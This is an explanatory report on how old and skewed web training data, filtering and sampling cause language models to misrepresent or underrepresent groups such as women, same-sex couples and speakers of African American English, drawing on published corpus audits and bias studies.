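# Outdated training data and the underrepresentation of social groups in language model outputs

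## Background: how a language model comes to describe people

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting one word after another. Its predictions come from patterns in a training corpus, a very large body of text that the developers collect, much of it from the web. Every corpus has a cutoff, the date of its newest text. When someone asks the program for a story about a surgeon, or for a typical family for a school exercise, those patterns largely determine who appears in the answer. The text accumulated over many years, and some groups wrote or appear in far more of it than others. The answer can therefore describe a population as it used to be, or misrepresent it in ways that were never accurate.

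### From a corpus to a prediction

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate prediction with the words "so long and thanks for". Given that opening, their example model assigns a probability of 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that". To write instead of merely predicting, the program draws a random number, picks a word according to these odds, adds it to the text, works out new odds and draws again. The name for this is sampling. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference hardly matters here.)

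The probabilities a language model gives to possible next words depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. During pretraining, the first stage of learning, the model predicts each next word in the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word more likely. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that begin "The surgeon said that", and the next word is "he" in 80% of them and "she" in 20%. If the model gives "he" the probability *p* and "she" the rest, its average penalty for that word is −0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.8. Training thus favours the proportions found in the corpus, however they came about. Jurafsky and Martin give "The professor said that he" as an example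 of a phrase that, if repeated often, could teach a model to associate professors only with men. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), its report on the model Gopher, DeepMind likewise expected models trained with this objective to reflect the biases of their data, and found that making the model larger did not remove them.

A model conditions on the whole prompt, so if its corpus contains both old and new text, it can assign different probabilities to the same description of a person in a story set in a hospital in 1955 and in one set in a hospital today. Prompts that give no hint of a date are a problem because nothing in them favours the recent part of the corpus over the rest.

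It also matters whose language the corpus contains. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, treat any corpus as a sample from a variety of language, defined by the social background of the people who produced it, the setting and the period. On this account, a model of "English" is a model of how particular people wrote in particular places and years, even if nobody has worked out which. When a reviewer objected that web corpora are now too large to be samples, Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, answered that anything short of all human speech and writing is a sample, and that unequal access to technology skews the one drawn from the web.

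### What tuning changes

Straight after pretraining, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a deadline for a gambling law and some remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on the same base, named Bush, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

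Developers turn the raw model into the tuned one in stages. They first continue the next-word training, but only on example questions and answers. They then tune the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developers use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that scores how well any answer matches them. The language model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on the compared pairs themselves. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, developers now also reward correct answers directly.

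Preference tuning encourages some whole answers and discourages others, which can have side effects. Lambert gives the example that raters tended to like longer answers, so tuned models became wordier. Tuning can also change how a model describes people. If raters prefer stories with a varied cast, or a company instructs them to favor such stories, the surgeons in the tuned model's stories will become less like those in the corpus. The stories may still follow the corpus if raters don't notice who the surgeon is.

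The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which is the product people use and may combine several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. The system adds another layer between the training data and the reader. A system that searches the web can quote figures published after its model's training cutoff, but it may not run a search before it generates a fictional person, such as a surgeon.

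### One surgeon and a thousand surgeons

An open prompt, such as "Write a story about a surgeon", leaves the group identity of the people described up to the model. If the surgeon is a white man of fifty, the model has made no mistake, because the story isn't about a real surgeon. As *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) points out, an invented character has no true demographic identity, so "no single generation is an error". But if a thousand people send the same prompt, the surgeons in their stories form a distribution, which can leave out a group.

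*Scaling Language Models* uses the term distributional bias for a bias that appears only across many samples. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, contrast it with "pointwise" stereotyping, which a reader can spot in a single answer. Their example is a program that writes fantasy stories in which the villains are always male. No single story is objectionable, and someone who read three would have no reason to suspect a bias.

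An individual user is in a poor position to judge whether a model underrepresents a group. If a group makes up 5% of a country's surgeons and a model matches this figure exactly, a user who asks for ten stories, each about one surgeon, still has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of getting no surgeon from that group. The group's absence from ten stories is therefore very weak evidence of underrepresentation. A thousand stories should include around fifty such surgeons, so chance could not plausibly explain a complete absence.

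Any count of this kind yields a group share, the proportion of people, mentions or generated characters that belong to a group. A group is underrepresented only relative to a stated reference, a measured distribution such as a census or a labour survey, in which its share is higher. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) expresses the comparison as a representation ratio, which is the group's share of the characters divided by its share in the reference. A ratio below one means the group is underrepresented. Suppose 300 of the thousand surgeons are women, in a country where women are half the residents and a quarter of the working surgeons. Women are then underrepresented relative to the population, with a ratio of 0.6, but overrepresented relative to the profession, with a ratio of 1.2.

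Published measurements use different references. *Laissez-Faire Harms* compares its generated characters with the US census, among other references, while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad test suite, measures how far mentions of groups depart from an even split. An ethnic group that makes up 6% of residents and 6% of the generated characters scores 1, a perfect match, against the census, but 0.3 against an even split among five groups. Neither score is enough to determine what the group's share should be. That requires a target, which is a distribution that someone has argued the outputs should match for a stated use.

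### When a low share is a harm

Writers on the subject usually distinguish allocational harm, which concerns how jobs, loans or other goods are distributed, from representational harm, which concerns how a group is portrayed or left out. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) takes this distinction from Crawford (2017) and lists underrepresentation among the representational harms, along with stereotyping and denigration. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (2021) also includes text that misrepresents the distribution of groups in the population. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines representational harm more narrowly, as someone being represented in a negative, stereotypical or unfair way, which describes insulting portrayals better than omissions. The same paper notes that representational harm often contributes to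 allocational harm. For example, a reader who has met only male surgeons in stories may bring that expectation to a hiring committee.

Defining an absence as a harm, however, assumes an effect that has to be shown. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what a system does with words from the effects this has in the world, and places the harm in the effects. On this account, a tally of a thousand surgeons in a system's output measures the system's behaviour, and showing that anyone is worse off takes further evidence.

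### Four sources of a wrong picture

Suppose 30% of a country's surgeons today are women, but almost none of the surgeons in a model's stories are. This gap could have at least four different causes.

A model's training text may be old. If most of the text about surgeons dates from around 2010, when a group made up 20% of surgeons, a model that matches that text will make 20% of the surgeons in its stories members of that group. The lag between the stories and the present is then about sixteen years.

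A group may also be underrepresented in the text itself. Perhaps newspapers profiled male surgeons more often than female ones even in 2010, or female surgeons wrote less of the material that ended up on the web. Women might then make up 12% of the surgeons in the corpus, which need not match their share of the profession in any recent year. Newer text would not fix this if it had the same gap.

Training and sampling can distort a group's share of the output even when the corpus has that share right. In the simplest case, a program always picks the most likely next word. If "he" has a probability of 70%, the program writes "he" every time, and the words that share the other 30% never appear. Weidinger and colleagues named this practice as a possible technical cause of exclusionary language. The result is modal generation, in which nearly every character gets the single most likely identity.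 *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found it for gender in many occupations. When the skew in the output is larger than the skew in the data or in society, it is called amplification. Tuning can also have the opposite effect and raise an underrepresented group's share above its level in the corpus.

Last, society itself may be unequal. The 30% may be accurate and still partly result from barriers to women in medical training. Weidinger and colleagues describe a recruitment tool that Amazon built to rank applicants by their CVs. It marked down CVs containing the word "women", as in "women's chess club", because the company's past hiring had favoured men. Engineers corrected how it treated those terms, but the bias persisted and the company gave up the project. The company's records were current and described its hiring well enough, so the bias came from the hiring itself.

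The four causes can combine in a single output, and the tally of surgeons looks the same whichever of them is at work, but they need different remedies. Recent text helps with the first. The second needs text from and about the people who are missing, and the third needs changes to the training or sampling. When the cause is an unequal society, the data may contain no error to fix, and developers may instead have to decide what the stories should show.

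### The value lock-in argument of 2021

The worry about old text in particular goes back to two papers from 2021. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, March 2021) criticised the race towards ever larger language models, the best known of which was then OpenAI's GPT-3. In a short section on static data and changing social views, Bender and colleagues argue that social movements work partly by changing language, introducing new terms and new ways of framing events. A model trained on text written before such a change learns the older framing, and technology built on the model may then entrench it, a risk they call "value-lock".

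Bender and colleagues' main example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and they also wrote and revised articles about earlier incidents. A corpus collected before then would lack the new events and contain only the old accounts of earlier ones. Newer data would not solve another problem Bender and colleagues raised, which is that movements with little press coverage are never properly documented, and the press tends to overlook peaceful protest in favour of dramatic or violent scenes. They also doubted that even large corporations could afford to retrain their models fully and often enough to keep pace.

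In December 2021 Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, discussed this idea as "value lock-in", in which a technology fixes one period's norms and categories and is not updated as society changes. They illustrated how a norm can exclude people with an invented exchange in which a model is asked "What is a family?" and describes a man and a woman who marry and have children. The answer leaves out single parents, same-sex couples, unmarried parents and childless couples. Most of the paper's other sample dialogues are also invented. As examples of changing norms, they cited professions such as doctor and lawyer, for which "he" used to be the default pronoun, and the word "queer", which was once widely used as a slur and has since been reclaimed. A model that keeps to the earlier usage could make such changes harder.

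Weidinger and colleagues also described a possible feedback loop in which models repeat a norm, people adopt it in their own writing, that writing enters later corpora, and later models repeat the norm more strongly. The strength of the loop depends on quantities that they did not estimate. Suppose that people's new writing portrays 30% of surgeons as women, an old corpus portrays 20% as women, and models write 30% of all new text. If the models copy their corpus faithfully, a fresh corpus made only of new text reaches 27%, and the next reaches about 29%, so the loop slows the correction but does not stop it. If the models instead make every surgeon a man, each fresh corpus stays at 21% for as long as they do so. Lock-in in the strong sense therefore requires models that amplify the norm, models that change what people write, or new corpora that remain full of old text. Grieve and colleagues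 doubt that developers could keep machine-written text out of later corpora, and think that they should not try to exclude it altogether because it is becoming part of how people use language.

Goldberg soon replied to Bender and colleagues that for some purposes a model should reflect how people actually use language rather than how anyone thinks they should. Rogers, who discusses this reply, accepted the point but argued that by the same reasoning, a corpus of pages shared by Reddit users is a good basis for studying Reddit users and a poor one for a general-purpose model. Likewise, someone who wants a model of language as people use it today has as much reason to object to a corpus full of older text as someone who wants to change the language.

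Both papers argue about what could go wrong with the models of their day, and neither measured how far a model's portrayal of any group lagged behind the present. The evidence about Black Lives Matter concerns Wikipedia's editors, not language models. The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Lazaridou and others, cited by Weidinger and colleagues, in which models were worse at predicting text from a different period than their training data. Using a larger model did not help, but updating the model with new data did. The experiment measured how accurately models predict words, not how they portray women or same-sex couples. The doubt about retraining is also dated. Building a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but developers can tune an existing model on newer examples or connect it to the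 web. An updated product may still use an old base model, so a recent release date does not prove that its training text is recent. Researchers have since begun to date the contents of corpora directly.

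## How written text falls behind social change

A corpus mixes text from many years. Its picture of a group is more outdated when the text is older and when the group's situation changed faster over those years.

### The arithmetic of lag

Let *T* be the year of the cutoff, *w*(*a*) the fraction of the text that is *a* years old at that point, and *p*(*t*) a group's share of some population in year *t*. If the text from each year shows the group at its true share for that year, the corpus as a whole implies a share of

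Σ *w*(*a*) *p*(*T* − *a*),

where the sum runs over every age *a*. This is an average of the group's past shares, weighted by how much of the corpus comes from each year.

Suppose the share rises steadily, by *s* percentage points a year. Text that is *a* years old then shows the group *s* × *a* points below its share at the cutoff, and averaging over the corpus gives a shortfall of *s* times the mean age of the text. The population keeps changing after the cutoff but the corpus does not, so by the time someone uses the model the gap has grown to

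*s* × (mean age of the text + years since the cutoff).

For example, if women's share of surgeons rises by 0.5 points a year, the text has a mean age of eight years at the cutoff, and someone uses the model one year later, the gap is 0.5 × (8 + 1) = 4.5 points. If women now make up 30% of surgeons, the corpus implies 25.5%, a representation ratio of 0.85. The same gap lowers the ratio more for a smaller group. A minority that has grown at the same pace and now makes up 15% of surgeons would appear as 10.5%, a ratio of 0.7. If a group's share is shrinking, the corpus overstates it.

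When social change is steady, only the mean age of the text matters, but when it is abrupt, the distribution of ages matters too. Suppose a country opens marriage to same-sex couples, or a group adopts a new name, two years before the training cutoff. If the amount of text falls off exponentially with age and the mean is still eight years, only 22% of the corpus (1 − e^(−2/8)) dates from after the change. If the change came a month after the cutoff, the corpus would contain no text written after it.

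That calculation assumes people write about the group equally often every year, which is probably too pessimistic, since such a change tends to prompt more writing about the group. If people mention the group three times as often after the change, 46% of all mentions come from that later period, so the old name would still be slightly more common than the new one.

### How old web text is

The eight years in the example are an assumption, because few web pages carry a reliable date of writing. A web server can report when a page last changed, but Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found such a date on only about 17% of the pages in a 2019 crawl and the same proportion in a 2023 sample. Most of these dates don't show when the text was written. Among 7.4 million pages from the 2023 sample, 70% had a date within three seconds of the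 crawler's visit, because servers had assembled the pages on request and stamped them with the current time. An article from 2009 could therefore be dated 2023.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a corpus built from a single web crawl of April 2019. They looked up a million of its pages in the Internet Archive to see when each was first recorded. They estimated that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail of pages 10 to 20 years older than the crawl. If the 92% were spread evenly over those years and the rest averaged fifteen years old, the mean age would be about five years. This figure is rough because the Archive had records for only about 65% of the pages and sometimes first recorded a page many months after publication, and because the text on a page can be older or newer than its address.

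C4 came from one crawl, but many later corpora combine a decade of crawls. FineWeb-Edu, one of three corpora examined in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026), contains pages from crawls made between 2013 and 2025. If such a corpus drew equally on every year, its average page would have been crawled six years before the end of the period. Adding five years for the page's age when it was crawled gives a mean age of eleven years. A mean age of eight years is therefore plausible for web text, but the figure for a given corpus could be several years higher or lower.

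Restricting a corpus to recent crawls would remove some of the older text, but less than one might expect. Nearly all these corpora depend on the Common Crawl Foundation, which publishes roughly monthly snapshots of the open web. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who work at the foundation, explain that it builds each month's list of pages to fetch from the previous crawl's database, ranked by how central each site is in the web's network of links. Using crawls from 2020 to 2025, they estimated that about 40% of web domains form a persistent core that the crawler revisits every time.

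Most pages in two of Common Crawl's 2026 crawls came from addresses that it had visited before. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages, of which 0.7 billion, about a third, had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 479 million such pages out of 2.10 billion, or 23%. These figures don't measure the share of new text, because a page that the crawler reaches for the first time may have been online for fifteen years, and a newspaper's front page has new words every day at the same address.

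There is more direct evidence that recent crawls carry old content. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models further on crawls made after each model's cutoff, then tested them with questions drawn from the news. Five of the six models improved on events after the cutoff, but five of the six also improved on events before it. Öncel and colleagues attribute the improvement on earlier events mainly to revisited pages, which made up 60–70% of the addresses in the crawls and gave the models a second pass over old material.

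Developers keep much of this repetition on purpose. When the team behind FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, removed duplicates across all its crawls, it got worse models because the remaining text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. *TiC-LM* (2025) trained models on one crawl after another and found that those given only new text got much worse at predicting the older crawls. Mixing old text back in was essential to prevent this. The extra old text hurt performance on fast-moving subjects, such as the programming questions on Stack Overflow, and helped on stable ones, such as mathematics. How a society describes its minorities may well be closer to a fast-moving subject, but developers choose their mixtures mostly for general ability.

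New text can also carry old proportions through the feedback loop that Weidinger and colleagues described, in which models' own writing enters later corpora. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated from a sample of 5.1 million pages that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. If models wrote 24% of all new text and reproduced the 4.5-point gap from the surgeon example, new text as a whole would understate women's share by about 1.1 points on the day it appeared. This estimate is crude because the 24% counts pages, not words, and includes pages that a person wrote and a model only revised. But the share of pages with model-written or model-edited text has been rising by about eight points a year since January 2025.

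### The date that a model's knowledge matches

Most commercial models are trained on a corpus that nobody outside the company can inspect. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate how old a model's knowledge is without seeing the corpus. It defines the effective cutoff for a given source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version of that source that the model matches best.

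To find each model's effective cutoff, researchers collected about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles in 85 monthly versions each, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token, so it is low when a model gives the actual words a high probability. After discarding the most extreme values, they averaged the rest by month and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. The low point is often broad, so the cutoff is better understood as a period than as an exact month.

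Three models trained on a corpus called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on the March 2020 version of Wikipedia, as their documentation would suggest. The Pile includes a copy of Wikipedia from that month, which its makers counted three times. The RedPajama corpus includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model trained on it best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019, nearly four years earlier. When Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama for copies of the articles, they found that over 80% were versions from before 2023. These came from web crawls, and a crawl from 2023 could contain versions dating back to 2016.

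Developers try to remove repeated text, but the usual methods missed many of these copies. Some pairs of copies differed only in spacing or citation numbering, and a few were identical. The makers of the Falcon models excluded Wikipedia's own site from their web corpus, but copies on other sites remained. A Falcon model trained only on that corpus best matched the Wikipedia of around January 2020, although the corpus's newest crawl was from February 2023. Removing duplicates could also make a model's knowledge older. In a deduplicated version of the Pile, removing the two extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia gave older versions from the web more weight and moved the effective cutoff back.

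Wikipedia is a special case because a new version of an article is meant to replace the old one. When Cheng and colleagues applied the same method to *New York Times* articles, which stay unchanged after publication, perplexity began to rise around the date the training data ended. But a low point in perplexity near the cutoff does not mean that the news in a corpus is recent on average. A 2008 article about a hospital still describes its surgeons as they were in 2008, and the corpus contains no revised version of it. The effective cutoff is therefore a different quantity from the mean age in the lag formula, and separate tests are needed to decide whether old text explains a particular output.

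*LLMLagBench* (2025), which includes commercial models, compares the training cutoffs that developers state with cutoffs estimated from the models' answers. For many models, it estimates an earlier, partial cutoff as well as a final one. Anthropic stated a cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, while the estimates were February 2023 (partial) and December 2024 (final). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a developer's date may refer only to pretraining, and that human preference data collected later can add a little information about more recent events.

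A model can also have the date right while much of its content is old. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) infers the year that a model treats as the present from the verb tenses it associates with different years. Across 13 models that had not yet been tuned, the inferred year was close to the training cutoff. Such a model will tend to use the right tense after "In 2024 there", but it could still describe hospitals as they were ten years earlier.

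### Larger models and newer text

Weidinger and colleagues cited an experiment in which larger models did not make up for old text. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two models of the same size, tiny by today's standards, on equal amounts of text. One had text from 2018 and 2019, the years of the test articles, and the other had nothing later than September 2017. The outdated model's perplexity was 6% higher on one collection of news and 16% higher on another, and its disadvantage grew as the test articles got further from its training period. A model trained on recent text could even beat a 60% larger model trained only on older text.

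Performance deteriorated faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics, so a single figure for a model's lag leaves out much of the variation. The deterioration was worst for new words. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words, such as "Novichok", that were frequent in the test articles but rare or absent in the older text. The outdated model's perplexity was about 110 on these words, against 22 on all words. They also found that the model had difficulty with terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", for which public discussion had changed.

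When one of the new words first appeared in an article, the model's perplexity on it was about 695. The second time, it was only 76, provided the first mention was still within the text the model could use. An old model can therefore easily pick up a new term, such as a group's new name, from its prompt. It may use the current name in its answer if the user has written it, but an open prompt gives it no name to copy.

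Thomas and colleagues have since repeated the basic experiment on web corpora from the past decade. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of crawls in each corpus and tested every model on every year. Models did best on years close to their own and steadily worse on more distant ones, and they did worse when the test year came after the training year than when it came before. These models were also small, but the result fits the older one. The data was grouped by when pages were crawled, not when they were written, so old pages in each crawl should have made the years look more alike than they were.

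Part of the drift came from changes in web crawling rather than in society. In 2017 Common Crawl widened its coverage of the web, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. A group's share of the text could jump in such a year just because the crawler reached different writers.

### Whether text keeps pace with the society it describes

The lag formula depends on the assumption that text from a given year shows a group at its true share for that year. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) is the longest test of this assumption. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. Garg and colleagues used a separate set of embeddings for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, built from American books and other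 texts of that decade. For every occupation, they measured whether its word was closer to a set of words for women or a set for men, and compared the result with the US census.

In every decade, occupations that employed more women lay closer to the words for women. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% women, whichever decade the text came from. Averaged over occupations, the scores moved towards women from the 1950s to the 1990s, closely following women's share of the jobs. The scores for Asian Americans, based on surnames, followed their occupational share in a similar way. The text of each decade therefore roughly tracked the labour market, although data grouped by decade could easily hide a lag of three or four years.

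Another possibility is that text mainly records which jobs are women's and which are men's, a division so durable that any decade's census would fit. *When More Data Is Not Enough* gives some support to this reading. The study further trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on English text from one decade at a time, from the 1910s to the 2010s. It compared the resulting models with occupation data from the 1950s, 1970s and 1990s, and got three curves of almost the same shape. Any correlation across occupations has this weakness, because nursing can remain the job with the most women and engineering one of those with the fewest while women's share rises in both. The averages over time in Garg and colleagues' work are better evidence, since they track the level of women's share and not just the order of occupations.

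Text matches the attitudes of its period less closely than it matches the jobs. The BERT study also compared its models with surveys of attitudes toward men and women, and the best match for a survey did not always come from text of the same period. Agreement rose and fell over the century, with delayed responses to major events. Adding more text did not by itself improve agreement. Models trained on everything from the 1950s up to a given decade behaved much like models trained on single decades, but with a systematic lag, as one would expect when older text stays in the training data. Garg and colleagues had found better agreement on a narrower question. The adjectives closest to words for women in text from the 1970s and 1990s were largely those that people had rated as feminine in studies from 1977 and 1990.

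Even where text follows employment, it can exaggerate how male or female an occupation is. In an embedding built from Google News articles, Garg and colleagues compared each occupation's gender score with women's actual share of the job in 2015 and with ratings of how stereotypically male or female people thought it was. The actual shares accounted for 41% of the variation in the scores and the stereotypes for 66%. With both in the same regression, only the stereotypes remained statistically significant. The raters were online workers who may not represent the country, and the articles came from earlier years than the employment figures. Stereotypes may also partly reflect an earlier labour market, in which case some of the apparent exaggeration is lag, which the regression cannot distinguish from exaggeration.

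Novels give the clearest examples of portrayals that do not simply lag behind reality. For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 bestselling novels from the 1950s to the 2010s and fine-tuned modern language models on one decade at a time. They had each model complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" fifty times each. With Llama 3 70B, the chief executive was a woman in 8% of completions after tuning on the 1950s and in 22% after tuning on the 2010s. The rise was not steady, as the figure was 4% for both the 1960s and the 1980s. In completions about a woman's fiancé, the share of same-sex couples rose from 2% to 12%, with nearly all of the increase after the 1980s.

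With fifty completions, 8% is four chief executives and 22% is eleven, so the smaller changes between decades could be chance. The models had also learned from much modern text before the tuning, and bestsellers are a narrow sample of what people write. But Madhusudan and colleagues found similar patterns with three different models, which suggests that the novels caused much of the change.

The trend went the other way for mathematicians. The mathematician was Black in 28% of completions after tuning on novels from the 1950s and in 6% after tuning on novels from the 2010s. This fall is partly because the later models mentioned race less often, and the share of white mathematicians also halved. Among completions that identified the character as white, Asian or Black, 14 of 25 mathematicians were Black for the 1950s and 3 of 12 for the 2010s. These samples are very small, and the 1950s figure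 is very unlikely to reflect the actual share of American mathematicians who were Black. If the fall is real, replacing the older novels with recent ones would make Black mathematicians rarer in the model's stories.

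## Which groups are missing from the text

Even text written this year can misrepresent a country's surgeons. A sentence about a surgeon reaches a language model only if someone writes it, a crawler collects the page, and the developers' filters let it through. A group's share of the text can change at each step.

The arithmetic is simplest with odds, here the number of women for every man. If 30% of surgeons are women, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If writers mention the average female surgeon 0.6 times as often as the average male one, the odds in new text are 0.26. If the crawler then collects text about women at 0.9 times the rate for men, and the filters keep it at 0.95 times the rate, the odds fall to 0.22, and women make up 18% of the surgeons in the corpus. Each step multiplies the odds by its own ratio, so a filter that looks harsh can still account for little of the total gap.

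### Who writes and who gets written about

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) collects figures on the people behind the sources that developers then valued most: Wikipedia, books, news and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Women and people from rural areas have long been scarce among Wikipedia's editors. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29. In 2018, racial minorities were 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff. These figures are old, and Reddit's user base in particular may have changed a good deal since.

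Access also differs between countries. In a sample of pages from C4, the corpus built from a 2019 web crawl, 51% were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, although *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* ranks both among the countries with the most English speakers. Server location is a poor guide to where a page was written, since a Nigerian newspaper may well rent a server in the United States. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses what website owners write about themselves, drawing on 10.3 million sites with an "about" page from crawls made between 2020 and 2023. Most of the sites whose country could be identified were American or British. Three-quarters belonged to organisations, and the individuals were most often artists, designers, writers and others in creative or media work.

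In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) focused mainly on the people mentioned in web text, who may not have written any of it. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, identified the names of people, matched them to Wikipedia entries and looked up each person's gender. Before any harm or quality filter had run, women accounted for 21% of the mentions, a representation ratio of 0.43 relative to a population that is half women.

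Some of this gap comes from the method, which misses everyone without a Wikipedia entry and relies on a database that contains more men than women. Some of it reflects history, because a page written in 2024 may be about a king or a general. But the samples came from a recent crawl, and the error in the 21% figure would have to be very large for the true figure to be close to half.

### What the crawler reaches

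Common Crawl ranks sites by their links, so a small community's newsletter, which few other sites link to, is less likely to enter a corpus than a national newspaper. How much this affects any particular group is hard to estimate because researchers cannot count pages that the crawler never fetched.

Developers also run their own crawlers and choose where they start. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a crawl for PDF files that began from academic sites and paper repositories. The resulting documents make up 13.6% of the model's main training mix, so people who write academic papers supply about a seventh of the text. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.04%.

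### Blocklists

C4 excludes every page that contains a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. The list, which includes the word "sex", was created to keep such terms out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* sorted 100,000 of the pages deleted from C4 into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The paper also searched for 22 kinds of identity term, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Terms for sexual orientations, such as "gay" and "bisexual", were most strongly associated with deletion. In a hand-checked sample of deleted pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning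 "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. So C4's makers probably wanted to remove most of these pages, but a substantial minority were not the kind they were targeting.

Using a classifier trained on tweets, the auditors estimated that the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6% in White-aligned English. A page in African American English was therefore about 0.62 times as likely to be kept as one in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English accounted for only 0.07% of C4's pages. This implies a share of only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied, so the blocklist worsened a severe shortage that mostly existed already.

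Part of that earlier shortage may be an artefact of the classification, which counts a Black lawyer's website in standard English as White-aligned. C4's language filter may also have contributed, since it had already discarded any page to which it gave less than a 99% probability of being English.

Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the same word list to their 2024 samples, and it removed 4.0% of the mentions of women and 2.2% of the mentions of men. They conclude that such filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women. The increase was small in their samples, where women's share of mentions fell from 21.5% to 21.2%, but it was probably larger in C4, whose makers removed whole pages rather than single sentences. Among Western women, the occupation that the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which many developers would regard as the intended result.

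Filtering may remove a larger share of text about transgender people than of text about cisgender people. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list had flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages apply only to the flagged sentences, not to all text about either group. A different list, made up mainly of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones because it lacks the relevant vocabulary.

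Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. One sentence they would have kept described a film's characters, including an African American drag queen. The 500 sentences deliberately overrepresented cases where the automated tools disagreed, so this percentage shouldn't be taken as the filters' general error rate.

### Filters for "quality"

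Quality filters usually remove far more text than blocklists do. Hugging Face, the company behind the FineWeb corpus, treats data as lower quality if it lowers the trained model's performance. OpenAI used an older approach for GPT-3. It trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from a random sample of the web, then favoured pages that resembled the first group.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than pieces about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered an article's score by 5 points. The filter also gave unreliable news sites about the same scores as reliable ones.

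For 968 of the schools, Gururangan and colleagues compared the average score with data on the local area. With other factors held constant, a school newspaper in an entirely urban county would score about 7 points higher than one in an entirely rural county. Doubling local house prices would raise the score by one point, as would a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. The filter favours better-off and better-educated places, but location is a weak predictor of a school's score, since all the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

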